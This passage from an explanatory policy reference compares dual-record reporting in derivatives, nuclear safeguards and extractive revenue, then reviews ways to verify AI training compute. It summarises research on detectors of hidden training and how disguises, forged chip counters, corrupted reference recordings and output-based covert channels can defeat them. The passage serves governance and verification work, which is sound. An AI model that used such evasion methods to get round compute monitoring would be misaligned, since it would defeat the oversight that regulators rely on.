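ESMA spent a year reviewing the EU's rules on reporting financial transactions, including two-sided reporting, and published its conclusions in July 2026. Firms named two-sided reporting as one of their three largest sources of cost, and non-financial firms ranked it first. Sending the reports is a material cost, but firms consistently said the main cost was the reconciliation that follows, because they have to investigate mismatches, contact the other party and send corrections.

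ESMA estimates that firms spend between €1.0 billion and €4.2 billion a year running their reporting under EMIR and two related sets of rules. The range is wide because ESMA had to extrapolate from the answers of a small group of firms. ESMA has no separate figure for the second report, so the review's figures cannot show whether that report is worth the money.

The benefits are even harder to price. Two independent reports let a regulator check whether the data are consistent and notice when something is missing. ESMA rejected a complete move to one-sided reporting because regulators would lose that check. But it also concluded that when the two reports largely duplicate each other, reconciling them is not worth the cost.

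ESMA's compromise is to expand delegated reporting. When a financial firm trades with a non-financial one, the financial firm would report for both sides, as EMIR already requires when the non-financial firm is small. The repository could then stop reconciling those trades. Non-financial firms make up about 55% of the parties that have to report but account for less than 10% of trades, so the change would relieve many firms while affecting a small share of the data. ESMA would leave the rules for trades between two financial firms until later, and might let both continue to report some or all of the details.

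ISDA wants to go further and have only one party report. It points out that the compromise is flawed because two versions of a trade supplied by the same firm will always match. The non-financial firm would still have to provide any details the other firm could not know, and check that they were right. It would therefore still bear some of the cost, and the regulator would lose the independent second account.

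ISDA also argues that other checks work better. EMIR separately requires the parties to confirm their trades with each other and reconcile their portfolios. Many also exchange collateral as the value of a contract changes, so if they disagree about its terms, they soon disagree about how much collateral is owed. Where a clearing house stands between the parties, it already holds a reconciled record and could do the reporting.

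Firms that exchange money every day will usually discover any disagreement between their records, so their own checks work well against errors. But those checks protect the firms from each other, and the regulator takes no part in them. If both firms wanted to mislead the regulator about a trade, they could reconcile the true terms privately and report the same false ones. Two-sided reporting would not stop them either, so the second report adds less protection against collusion than its supporters might hope.

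The EU has not yet settled whether to keep two-sided reporting. In an interim report, ESMA (2026) noted that a few respondents, notably public authorities, wanted to keep it. ESMA's main recommendations need changes to EU law, and until the law changes, both parties to most derivatives will go on reporting them. According to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, the single system that ESMA eventually wants, in which firms report each transaction once for all purposes, could be in place by the second half of 2031.

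### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Under its model safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, each country divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas" and keeps an account for each one. When a batch of material moves between areas, the shipper records a decrease and the receiver records an increase. The country reports these changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month, and the agency matches shipments with receipts.

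A country that plans to export more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material, which for plutonium means one kilogram, normally has to tell the agency at least two weeks before preparing it for shipment. The importing country also gives notice. Inspectors can therefore measure and seal the material before it leaves, and the agency knows which receipt to expect. This makes it easy to notice if a batch leaves one country and never appears in the other's account.

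No measurement of plutonium is exact, so a shipper and a receiver can honestly report different amounts for the same shipment, which they could not do with a sum of money. The agency calls the gap a shipper-receiver difference. The receiver enters it in its account as a separate item, so the shipper's original figure stays visible.

To judge whether a difference is suspicious, the agency compares it with the uncertainty of the measurements. Suppose the shipper measures 10.00 kg of plutonium and the receiver 9.94 kg, and each measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.02 kg. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is:

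√(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028 kg

The difference of 0.06 kg is about 2.1 times this figure. Random error alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one shipment in 30. A gap this unusual justifies measuring again, but it is nowhere near enough to accuse anyone of theft.

Small differences can matter more if they all go in the same direction. If each of 100 shipments arrives 0.02 kg short, none of them will look odd, but together they are 2 kg short. Random errors would typically add up to only about 0.28 kg, so either an instrument is biased or somebody is removing material. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, so it has to watch the running total as well as each shipment.

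Inspectors also check the material itself. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. These checks matter because the two reports are often less independent than they appear. When material moves within a country, the same government sends the agency both the shipper's figures and the receiver's. A government that wanted to divert material could make the figures agree, but it would also have to keep the inspectors' instruments from detecting the loss.

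The IAEA does not appear to publish a match rate that can be compared with ESMA's. The best-known failure of its system came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had been inspecting regularly. Iraq had not declared the work, so the accounts contained no shipments or receipts to compare. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it.

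### Oil and mining revenue

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) began in 2003, amid concern that payments from oil, gas and mining companies were disappearing before reaching government treasuries. More than 50 countries now take part. In the traditional procedure, companies report what they paid in taxes, royalties and fees, and government bodies report what they received. An independent administrator, often an accounting firm, compares the figures and publishes the results. A committee of officials, companies and campaign groups oversees the work and decides which payments are large enough to include.

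In a hypothetical example, a mining company reports paying $105 million and the government reports receiving $98 million. The administrator finds that $4 million went to a provincial government that had not reported, and that the treasury recorded another $2 million in January, after the year ended. This leaves $1 million unexplained, and the public can ask the ministry where it went.

It helps that the two sides have opposing interests. A company wants credit for every payment it made, so it will not help a corrupt official hide one unless it gets something in return. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the state uses a third party's records to check a taxpayer.

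But the comparison covers only the payments a company has made. If the company sells its oil too cheaply to a subsidiary abroad, it will owe less tax, and its payment will still match the government's receipt. Matching figures therefore do not show that the company paid what it should have, nor do they show what the government did with the money.

Nigeria's first EITI audits, covering 1999 to 2004, examined the flow of oil as well as the flow of money. The auditors pointed out that oil was measured at the export terminals and not at the wells. Without a reliable measurement at the wells, nobody could tell how much oil had gone missing on the way to the terminals, and comparing payments would not have shown this either.

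Reconciliation is also slow. The EITI allows countries to publish figures for the second-to-last complete financial year, so an official who mishandled the money may have moved on by the time they appear. In countries with strong public auditing, administrators kept finding differences that were small or easily explained. Some of these countries, including Norway and Germany, began to question whether another full reconciliation was worth the expense.

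Since 2019, the EITI has expected governments and companies to publish their data routinely through their own websites and reporting systems, instead of waiting for a special report. It has also allowed some countries to replace full reconciliation if they can show that their data are already reliable. Norway now relies on routine publication, and Germany has tried an alternative in which reviewers assess the government's procedures for collecting and auditing payments.

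Dropping the comparison gets figures to the public sooner and saves money, but it is risky because small differences in the past do not prove that the comparison was unnecessary. Companies and officials knew that an administrator would compare their figures, which may be one reason the figures agreed, much as invoices seem to have led Chilean firms to report honestly before any inspector arrived. Countries with weak auditing have more to lose by dropping the comparison.

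### Where misreporting goes next

Each system makes it hard for one party to hide a transfer that the other has reported. Most of the remaining opportunities to hide something are outside the transfer.

| System | What the comparison can expose | Where misreporting can move |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | A sale to another firm that the seller leaves out | Sales to households, and invented purchases |
| Company tax in Ecuador | Revenue below the third-party figure | Costs |
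| EU derivatives | A trade that only one party reports, or reports wrongly | Trades that both parties misdescribe or leave out |
| Nuclear material | A batch that leaves one site and does not reach another | Material and sites that a country never declares |
| Oil and mining revenue | A payment that an official receives but does not record | The value of the oil or minerals, before any tax is due |

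This shift has been measured only in Ecuador, where it cancelled nearly all the gain. The result may not apply to other systems, because firms could easily report extra costs without anyone's help, while a country that wants undeclared plutonium has to build a facility to make it. The effect of matching depends on how hard it is to misreport something else instead, so an authority that begins to compare one figure should find out which related figures nobody else reports.

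Common identifiers make the comparison practical. Without them, a missing report looks the same as one filed under the wrong number, and an authority with four million unpaired records cannot investigate them all. The fall in unpaired derivatives reports suggests that shared formats and identifiers can remove many false alarms. However, they don't make the contents of a report true, because the two parties to an invented sale can give it a valid invoice number.

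Independent measurement can show which of two conflicting reports is wrong, and it can also contradict two reports that agree. Of these systems, only nuclear safeguards use it routinely. They have trained inspectors and laboratories, and countries hold nuclear material in relatively few places. Even so, measurement works only where inspectors know to look. Tax offices and derivatives regulators handle too many transactions to inspect each one, so they depend on the parties' opposing interests and on the threat of an audit, which has to be believable. In Ecuador, most firms ignored the authority's letter even though the authority already had the evidence.

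## Can measuring instruments or sealed logs replace a second record-keeper?

If the provider and the developer might both prefer the same false figure, an instrument could produce the second record instead. Nuclear inspectors already use instruments to check what countries report. For AI training, the instrument could be part of the chip, a probe on its power cable or a tap on the data centre's network.

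An instrument that can tell training from serving might also expose false claims that billing records cannot. In the earlier example, a developer claimed that 25 million chip-hours of training had gone to serving an older model, and the provider could confirm only that it had supplied the hours.

### A log written by the chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep a log of their own work. A chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would occasionally pause the chip and copy the model's weights (its parameters) from the chip's memory. The pauses would be random so that a developer could not prepare for them. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would keep only a hash, or fingerprint, of it.

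The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each one. The two sides would then check that the training described in the transcript produces those weights. A genuine transcript would show how much compute the run had used.

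Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable, because a large run leaves traces on many chips. Shavit calculated that for a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. That assumes each chip saves its weights only once every ten days. One inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. The calculation covers only runs that reach twice the target size, so to catch runs at a threshold of 10²⁵, a verifier would have to set the target at half that and inspect more chips.

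The chipmaker would have to ensure that chips ran only firmware with built-in logging. Shavit worried that a chipmaker and a developer might collude on firmware that secretly disables the logging. The financial ties described earlier make this worry more relevant. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, and Google both designs chips and trains models, though there is no evidence that either has done this. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. Because the firmware could not easily distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling, Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt.

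No one appears to have built such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveyed the field in April 2026 and concluded that both on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training still need research. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

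### Reading the chip's existing counters

Chips already report readings such as power use, temperature and memory use, known as telemetry. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, reveal that a chip is training a model. The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, using up to eight chips at a time. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total and included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing.

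The detector classified 98.2% of the recordings correctly, but it flagged about 3% of the non-training recordings as training. If that rate held in a data centre with 25,000 chips serving users, the detector would wrongly flag about 750 of them at any moment.

The researchers also disguised training in 20 general ways over five rounds, improving the detector after each round. The improved detector caught every disguise it had already encountered. In the hardest test, the researchers used new disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the detector worked, and it caught these 43% to 87% of the time.

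A detector that misses a training run in half of its checks could still catch one that lasts for weeks, provided the misses are independent of each other. They may not be, because a disguise that works for one minute may well work for the next.

These results also depend on the readings being genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that even the H100 has no sealed log and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The paper gives this as background and does not test it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly warns that chipmakers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. The telemetry paper acknowledges that a monitoring system would need protected counters, signed readings and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

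A provider that controls the host computer could read the counters without trusting its customer, which would help against a developer acting alone. But the readings would be part of the provider's record, and a provider willing to falsify its billing data could falsify them too.

Monfared and colleagues explore a method that does not use the counters. The verifier sends the chip a series of timed calculations, and a chip that is busy with other work returns the results late. The researchers describe these delays as rough indicators rather than proof. A delay may show that the chip is doing other work, but not whether that work is training.

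### Measuring the current from outside

A verifier's own probe does not depend on the operator's software. (The operator is whoever runs the chips, which may be the provider or a developer with its own data centre.) Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured changes in the current about ten million times a second.

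The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 activities unrelated to AI. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training is recognisable partly because the chip briefly draws less power when it updates the model's weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise while it was still new to the detector. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule that checked specifically for the dip in power raised that to at least 98%.

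The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, hidden training that would normally take 25 million chip-hours would take about 35 to 81 million. Since the developer has to explain every chip-hour the provider recorded, a disguise that fools the probe makes the reconciliation harder to pass.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson taught a detector what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and had it flag everything else. The verifier therefore does not have to predict how somebody might disguise training.

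Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. The declared work was inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

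That alarm rate is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, and one alarm is too few to estimate a rate from. Even at that rate, if each of the 50,000 chips in the earlier example had its own monitor, the verifier would receive about 5,700 false alarms an hour. Some of the detection results come from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method, although the 188 episodes do not.

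The detector also depends on its reference recordings, the examples of declared work it learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector was in alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. A verifier would notice that failure, but might not notice if the operator trained a model while the reference recordings were being made, because the detector could then treat hidden training as normal and raise no alarm. Recordings from a single session were also unreliable. A detector that used them wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

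An alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator had not declared, which could be training or a physics simulation. Detectors that recognise training cannot identify which model was being trained. If they showed that a developer's 25 million chip-hours were training, the developer could still call them a failed experiment, which the European Commission does not count.

These experiments identified the kind of work running on one chip or a few. They did not measure training compute, although power readings can also help to estimate it, as in the Option B check. Nobody has shown that the same probes work across a cluster of thousands of chips. A verifier might not be able to save money by fitting them to a small sample, because an operator could see which chips had probes and run hidden work on others. Shavit's scheme avoids this problem because inspectors choose their chips afterwards.

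### Fingerprinting the traffic

Another proposal is to monitor the data that enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a network tap that commits the operator to a record of this traffic without revealing the contents to the verifier. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds a way to check the record later. Together, they would work as follows:

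1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a tap.
2. The tap overwrites spare fields in the messages and evens out their timing, because either could carry hidden information.
3. It hashes the contents in batches and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
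4. The operator stores the original data and may add a list of what each batch contains.
5. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random and asks for the originals. If one is missing or produces a different fingerprint, the operator has failed the check.
6. Computers in a sealed room at the operator's site rerun the declared work and compare the results with the originals. Each side supplies its own computer, and only a verdict on which the computers agree leaves the room.

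Random checks are effective because the number needed does not grow with the amount of traffic. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. In the earlier example, the hidden training took 23% of the chip-hours. If the same share of the fingerprinted records were false, 12 checks would give the verifier a better than 95% chance of finding a false one.

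But a hidden training run might account for a much smaller share of these records. Most of the data that chips exchange during training stays inside the cluster, where a tap on the outside connections cannot capture it. The tap is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of hidden work out, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it would not directly prevent the work itself. To follow the training, the verifier would need taps on the much faster links between the chips, or on the links that carry saved models to storage.

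The outer tap also has a gap. A model can give slightly different answers to the same question for innocent technical reasons, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could leak a one-terabyte model from a cluster of 200,000 chips this way in under three days. They suggest ways to narrow the gap, such as making answers exactly reproducible.

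Much of the hardware exists already. Cankaya's working paper points out that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has built the complete system for a data centre or tested it against a government that wanted to defeat it.

### Is total compute too coarse?

In the working paper, Cankaya also questions whether a verifier should be checking total compute at all. The paper's example is an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China that might require approval for each model before use, ban certain uses, or require models to reason in text people can read. Cankaya expects that knowing a model's total training FLOP, or how a country's compute divides between training and inference, would not be enough to detect secret development under such an agreement. A country could stay within its declared total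 and still run an approved model for a banned purpose.

Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every piece of work the chips perform. A verifier could use that evidence to check almost any rule, including rules the parties adopt later. The paper is a draft open to criticism, and Cankaya asks readers, among other questions, whether this approach is "trying too much".

The objection is persuasive for the agreement Cankaya has in mind, but less so for existing law. The EU and the American states set their thresholds in total training compute, so a check on a developer's declaration has to measure that total. It would also be hard to justify guards, sealed rooms and taps on every cable to find out whether a company used 9 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A coarse figure is an advantage here because the developer has to reveal less.

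### What a sealed log proves

The verifier needs to know that nobody has changed an instrument's records since they were made. A tamper-evident log links its entries by fingerprint, like the blockchain described earlier, so changing or removing one breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change, so the verifier has to receive the latest fingerprint regularly. After that, the owner cannot rewrite the earlier entries without being found out.

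A sealed log does not prove that an entry was true to begin with. If a developer receives 1,000 chip-hours and enters 600, the seal proves only that nobody has altered the 600 since. The seal also does not reveal a second log that the developer never mentioned.

A developer could fabricate even a detailed log. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang warn that if the developer produces all the commitments, it could invent a consistent set for calculations that never took place. They propose that the auditor install taps between the machines to provide independent evidence.

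A sealed log is more convincing if the instrument writes the entries directly, because then nobody can type in a false number. The log's accuracy then depends on whether the instrument measured correctly and was connected to all the chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that a training run took fewer than 10²⁶ operations while keeping the model's design and training data secret. The verifier would not have to trust the developer's arithmetic.

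Existing methods are far too slow to prove how a leading model was trained. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest system as of June 2026 took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input. Another system took about 250 seconds to prove one small step of fine-tuning on a model of the same size. Leading models are much larger, and training one takes millions of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving all of the training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

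Their own design would prove only randomly chosen parts of the training run. The developer would first commit to its training data, starting weights and model design. During training, the chips would fingerprint their intermediate results, and the auditor's taps would fingerprint the traffic between machines. If the auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that the results matched the fingerprints. Each proof would also include a running total of operations and would fail if that total passed the developer's declared limit.

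Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a proof of concept ready for use could exist within about three years. They also list 13 unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has done this, which seems to conflict with the fine-tuning system they describe. They may mean that earlier systems prove a simplified version of the arithmetic instead of the calculation the chips performed.

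The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which are both increasingly important in leading models. Even if it did, it would cover only declared runs, not training on chips the auditor did not know about.

### Who looks after the instrument

Each of these methods leaves somebody in a position to make the record wrong.

| Method | Who has to put it in place | What could make the record wrong |
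|---|---|---|
| Log on the chip | The chipmaker | Altered firmware, or a chipmaker that helps the developer |
| The chip's existing counters | Whoever controls the host computer | Forged or replayed readings |
| Current probe | Somebody with access to each machine | Bad reference recordings |
| Network tap | Inspectors, with the operator's cooperation | A connection that avoids the tap |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer, with taps installed by the auditor | Invented commitments, if there are no taps |

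An instrument therefore changes the record-keeper's job without removing it. The medieval customs controller had to be at the port every day to see what was on the ships. A probe can measure a chip continuously, but someone the verifier trusts has to attach it, make sure nobody moves it and check that it still works. Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably need continuous monitoring on site.

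Calibrating the monitor takes judgement as well as access. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor by running training that it should flag. The tests have to resemble the hidden work that worries the verifier, since a monitor may detect obvious training but miss disguised training. An operator that serves many models would have to declare all of them, and the verifier would need recordings of each, at an unknown expense.

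Access is a particular problem in a rented data centre. The provider owns the building and employs the people who can open the machines, so it is the obvious candidate to install the instruments. But if it also maintains them and passes on the readings, the verifier is again trusting the provider. Cankaya's working paper proposes that inspectors from varied backgrounds monitor one another. It leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and whether the verifier should have a representative in or near the building.

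Finally, somebody has to decide what an alarm means, since a fingerprint might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a random memory error. Cankaya warns that an operator could blame any anomaly on a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides would need to test the system to learn which faults are normal, and agree in advance how much more the operator must disclose when a fault looks suspicious.

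## Who should keep the second record of compute?

A verifier with good instruments still has to trust whoever looks after them. Kimpson found that an operator can make a monitor fail without raising an alarm by corrupting the reference recordings. Six candidates could look after the instruments or keep a written record instead: the provider, the chip maker, a public official stationed at the data centre, an accredited private auditor, a neutral repository that receives both firms' records, and an international inspectorate. A verifier can use more than one of them, since one party can write the second record while another compares it with the developer's.

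Chip time is awkward to record because, unlike warehouse stock, it leaves nothing behind to recount. The supplier and the customer may also be the same company. And a verifier needs to know what the chip time was used for, as well as how much was used.

The ratings in this table are this reference's own judgement.

| Candidate | Does it see the chip time? | Do its interests oppose the developer's? | Technical competence | Confidentiality | Legal reach | Cost |
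|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, but often not what the chips are doing | Sometimes | High | Good for totals, which it already has; poor for project details if it builds models | Strong at home, uncertain abroad | Low |
| Chip maker | Only if the owner shares data | Rarely, because developers buy its chips | High | Poor, because it supplies many rivals | Weak after the sale | Low |
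| Public official | Partly, with instruments | Yes, in principle | Scarce | Fairly good | One jurisdiction | High |
| Private auditor | No | Weakly, if the developer pays | High in principle, but few auditors exist | Fairly good | Wherever contracts allow | Moderate |
| Neutral repository | No | No, it is neutral | Enough for matching | Risky, because it holds everyone's data | Depends on the law behind it | Low once it exists |
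| International inspectorate | Partly, with instruments | Yes, if rival states supply the inspectors | Still to be built | Hardest, because secrets could cross borders | Treaty members only | Very high |

### The provider

Heim and colleagues make the main case for having the cloud provider keep the second record. They want providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do when they record payments, check who their customers are and stop illicit transfers. Providers would record their customers' compute use, check what customers report and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. They already have most of the data they would need. Regulators would also have few firms to supervise, because far fewer companies can host leading AI models than can hold deposits.

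Under their proposal, much of the information would stay with the provider, which might report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Regulators could also require automatic reports of large training runs. Automatic reports make a better second record because a provider that decides what looks suspicious may be judging its largest customer or a company it partly owns.

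The closest precedent is the foreign bank that kept its own account of a merchant's money. The bank had money at stake in every entry, but a cloud provider may have none at stake in the compute figure it gives a regulator.

The contract determines what the provider can see. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), reports that leading AI labs rent "bare metal" clusters and generally give the operator read-only access. On bare metal, the customer runs all the software on the machines. The provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues point out, and can presumably still measure power, but it may be unable to read the chips' own counters. Its record will therefore probably be good on how many chips a large developer had but weak on what those chips did.

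Heim and colleagues accept that providers would need supervision too, including spot checks and perhaps licences. A provider that needs this much supervision should not also decide whether its own record matches its customer's.

### The chip maker

A chip maker can tell a verifier how many chips it shipped and to whom, much as a country reports a shipment of nuclear material. But nuclear inspectors want to count the plutonium in the shipment, while a compute verifier wants to count the hours of computing that chips supply for years after they leave the factory. The chip maker takes no part in transferring those hours.

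Even the record of sales has gaps, and Nvidia may not know where all its chips ended up. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from chip designers such as Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or through distributors, which usually sell to a network of smaller resellers.

Nvidia apparently sees little of what its chips do, either. When it announced its monitoring software, it said its chips contain no tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Customers choose whether to install the software, since released as Fleet Intelligence, which is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. A small program on each machine sends readings such as utilisation, power, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them. The program cannot change the machine's settings, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can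 check what it collects.

These readings are close to what a verifier would want, but they cover only the chips that a customer enrols. A developer with 50,000 chips could install the program on 40,000 and show a verifier a complete record of those. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous data on faults from across its installed chips, but this would not show how many hours any one developer used.

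Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine. The chip signs a description of its configuration, and an Nvidia service compares this with the expected values, daily or on request. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100. A pass means that nobody has tampered with the configuration, but the check does not measure how long the chip worked.

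Location checks could help a verifier find chips missing from a developer's list, if those chips were switched on and connected. Nvidia is developing a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a suitable server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with a chip maker's profits. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported advanced chips.

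Chip makers are therefore better placed to help count chips than hours. They also have reasons to please developers, which are their customers and sometimes their investments. Google and Amazon design some of the chips they rent out, so for those chips the maker and the provider are the same company.

### Officials and auditors

A public official at the data centre could keep the second record, much as the medieval customs controller had to be at the port and write his own roll. The official would answer to the state and not depend on either firm for information. But unlike the controller, who could see the sacks of wool, the official cannot tell by looking at a rack of servers whether it is training a model, or even whether it works.

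Visual inspections can be fooled. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and staged non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, for inspectors. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone present and test that the equipment runs.

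Constant presence would also be expensive. Keeping one official at one site around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes about five full-time posts. Ten sites would need about 50 people, more than the 36 in the European Commission's evaluation unit. In the United States, Avellar and Grunewald expect the export control agency to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the $450 million requested for 2027. Officials are more useful for making surprise visits and witnessing instruments being set up.

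Private auditors could take on more of the routine work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for audits by independent experts with deep access to developers' confidential information, including how they allocate compute, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies to assess themselves or on governments alone to have the necessary expertise.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend level 1, which matches the best of current practice, as a baseline. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. Getting chip-hour records directly from cloud providers would fit level 2 well. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet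 technically or organisationally feasible.

To confirm a company's bank balance, an auditor writes to the bank, and the bank must reply directly to the auditor. An AI auditor can apply the same rule to compute records. But a bank balance still exists when the auditor asks about it, while chip-hours have already been used, so the AI auditor depends on records that someone else made while the chips were running.

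An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason to be less thorough. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditing firms. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies.

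The audit fee itself should not be a serious obstacle. At $2 per chip-hour, the 108 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost $216 million. An audit costing $1 million would add less than 0.5% to that.

### What chip-hour records give away

A rival that obtained the developer's own record from that example would see 59 million chip-hours charged to one project. Assuming 40% utilisation, it could work out that the training run took about 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rival also knew that the model had 400 billion parameters, it could calculate that the training run used about 35 trillion tokens, a figure many companies keep secret.

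Daily entries would reveal more. A sudden drop in training hours could mean that a model is nearly ready for release, and repeated restarts could mean that a run is in trouble. The hours spent serving users would give a rough measure of demand for the developer's products.

The provider's total is less sensitive than the project details because the provider already has it. A developer would especially want to keep the project details from a provider that builds its own models. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, customers might have to explain to the provider how they had used their compute. For Anthropic, that could mean describing its work to its competitors Google and Amazon. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that cloud customers already want assurance that their provider is not stealing their intellectual property.

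A separate verifier removes most of this conflict. The provider would send its record to the verifier and never see the developer's. The verifier could ask the provider about a particular week without having to explain why.

Records can also leak by accident. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nanos and colleagues found that one provider had given them a monitoring dashboard whose access key could read every other customer's data. They could see live chip utilisation, project names and how many requests customers' models were handling. They could also see the customers of companies that resold the provider's chips. The affected organisations included banks and a national intelligence agency. At another provider, a badly configured network exposed 532 machine names and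 other endpoints, some of which identified other customers.

The providers have since fixed the faults or confirmed in writing that they would. SemiAnalysis was promoting its forthcoming ratings of cloud companies, so it had a reason to choose striking examples, but it reproduced these problems on real systems. The exposed data overlap heavily with what a verifier would collect, so a careless verification scheme could give rivals another way to get such data.

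A verifier can reduce the danger by collecting less. The developer can replace project names with random codes. The verifier could normally hold only the fingerprints of both files and each customer's total, and read the detailed entries at the developer's premises during a check. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar precautions, such as letting only part of an audit team see certain information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The published result could be a single sentence stating whether the records support the developer's declaration.

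### Privacy, law and power

Some critics object to the monitoring itself. Sastry and colleagues cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, who worried in 2023 that greater visibility into computing could threaten privacy and civil liberties, and they consider the worry reasonable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in 2024 that requiring cloud companies to identify their customers clashes with privacy rules. The paper also expresses doubt that large-scale monitoring of what customers do would be legal or commercially viable.

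These objections are strongest against inspecting the content of customers' work or identifying every customer. Counting chip-hours requires neither, and the scheme would need to cover only the few companies that use enough chips to approach a threshold. Heim and colleagues add that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people's data more strictly than companies'. A scheduler log may still name the engineer who submitted each job, so the developer should remove those names before handing over the file.

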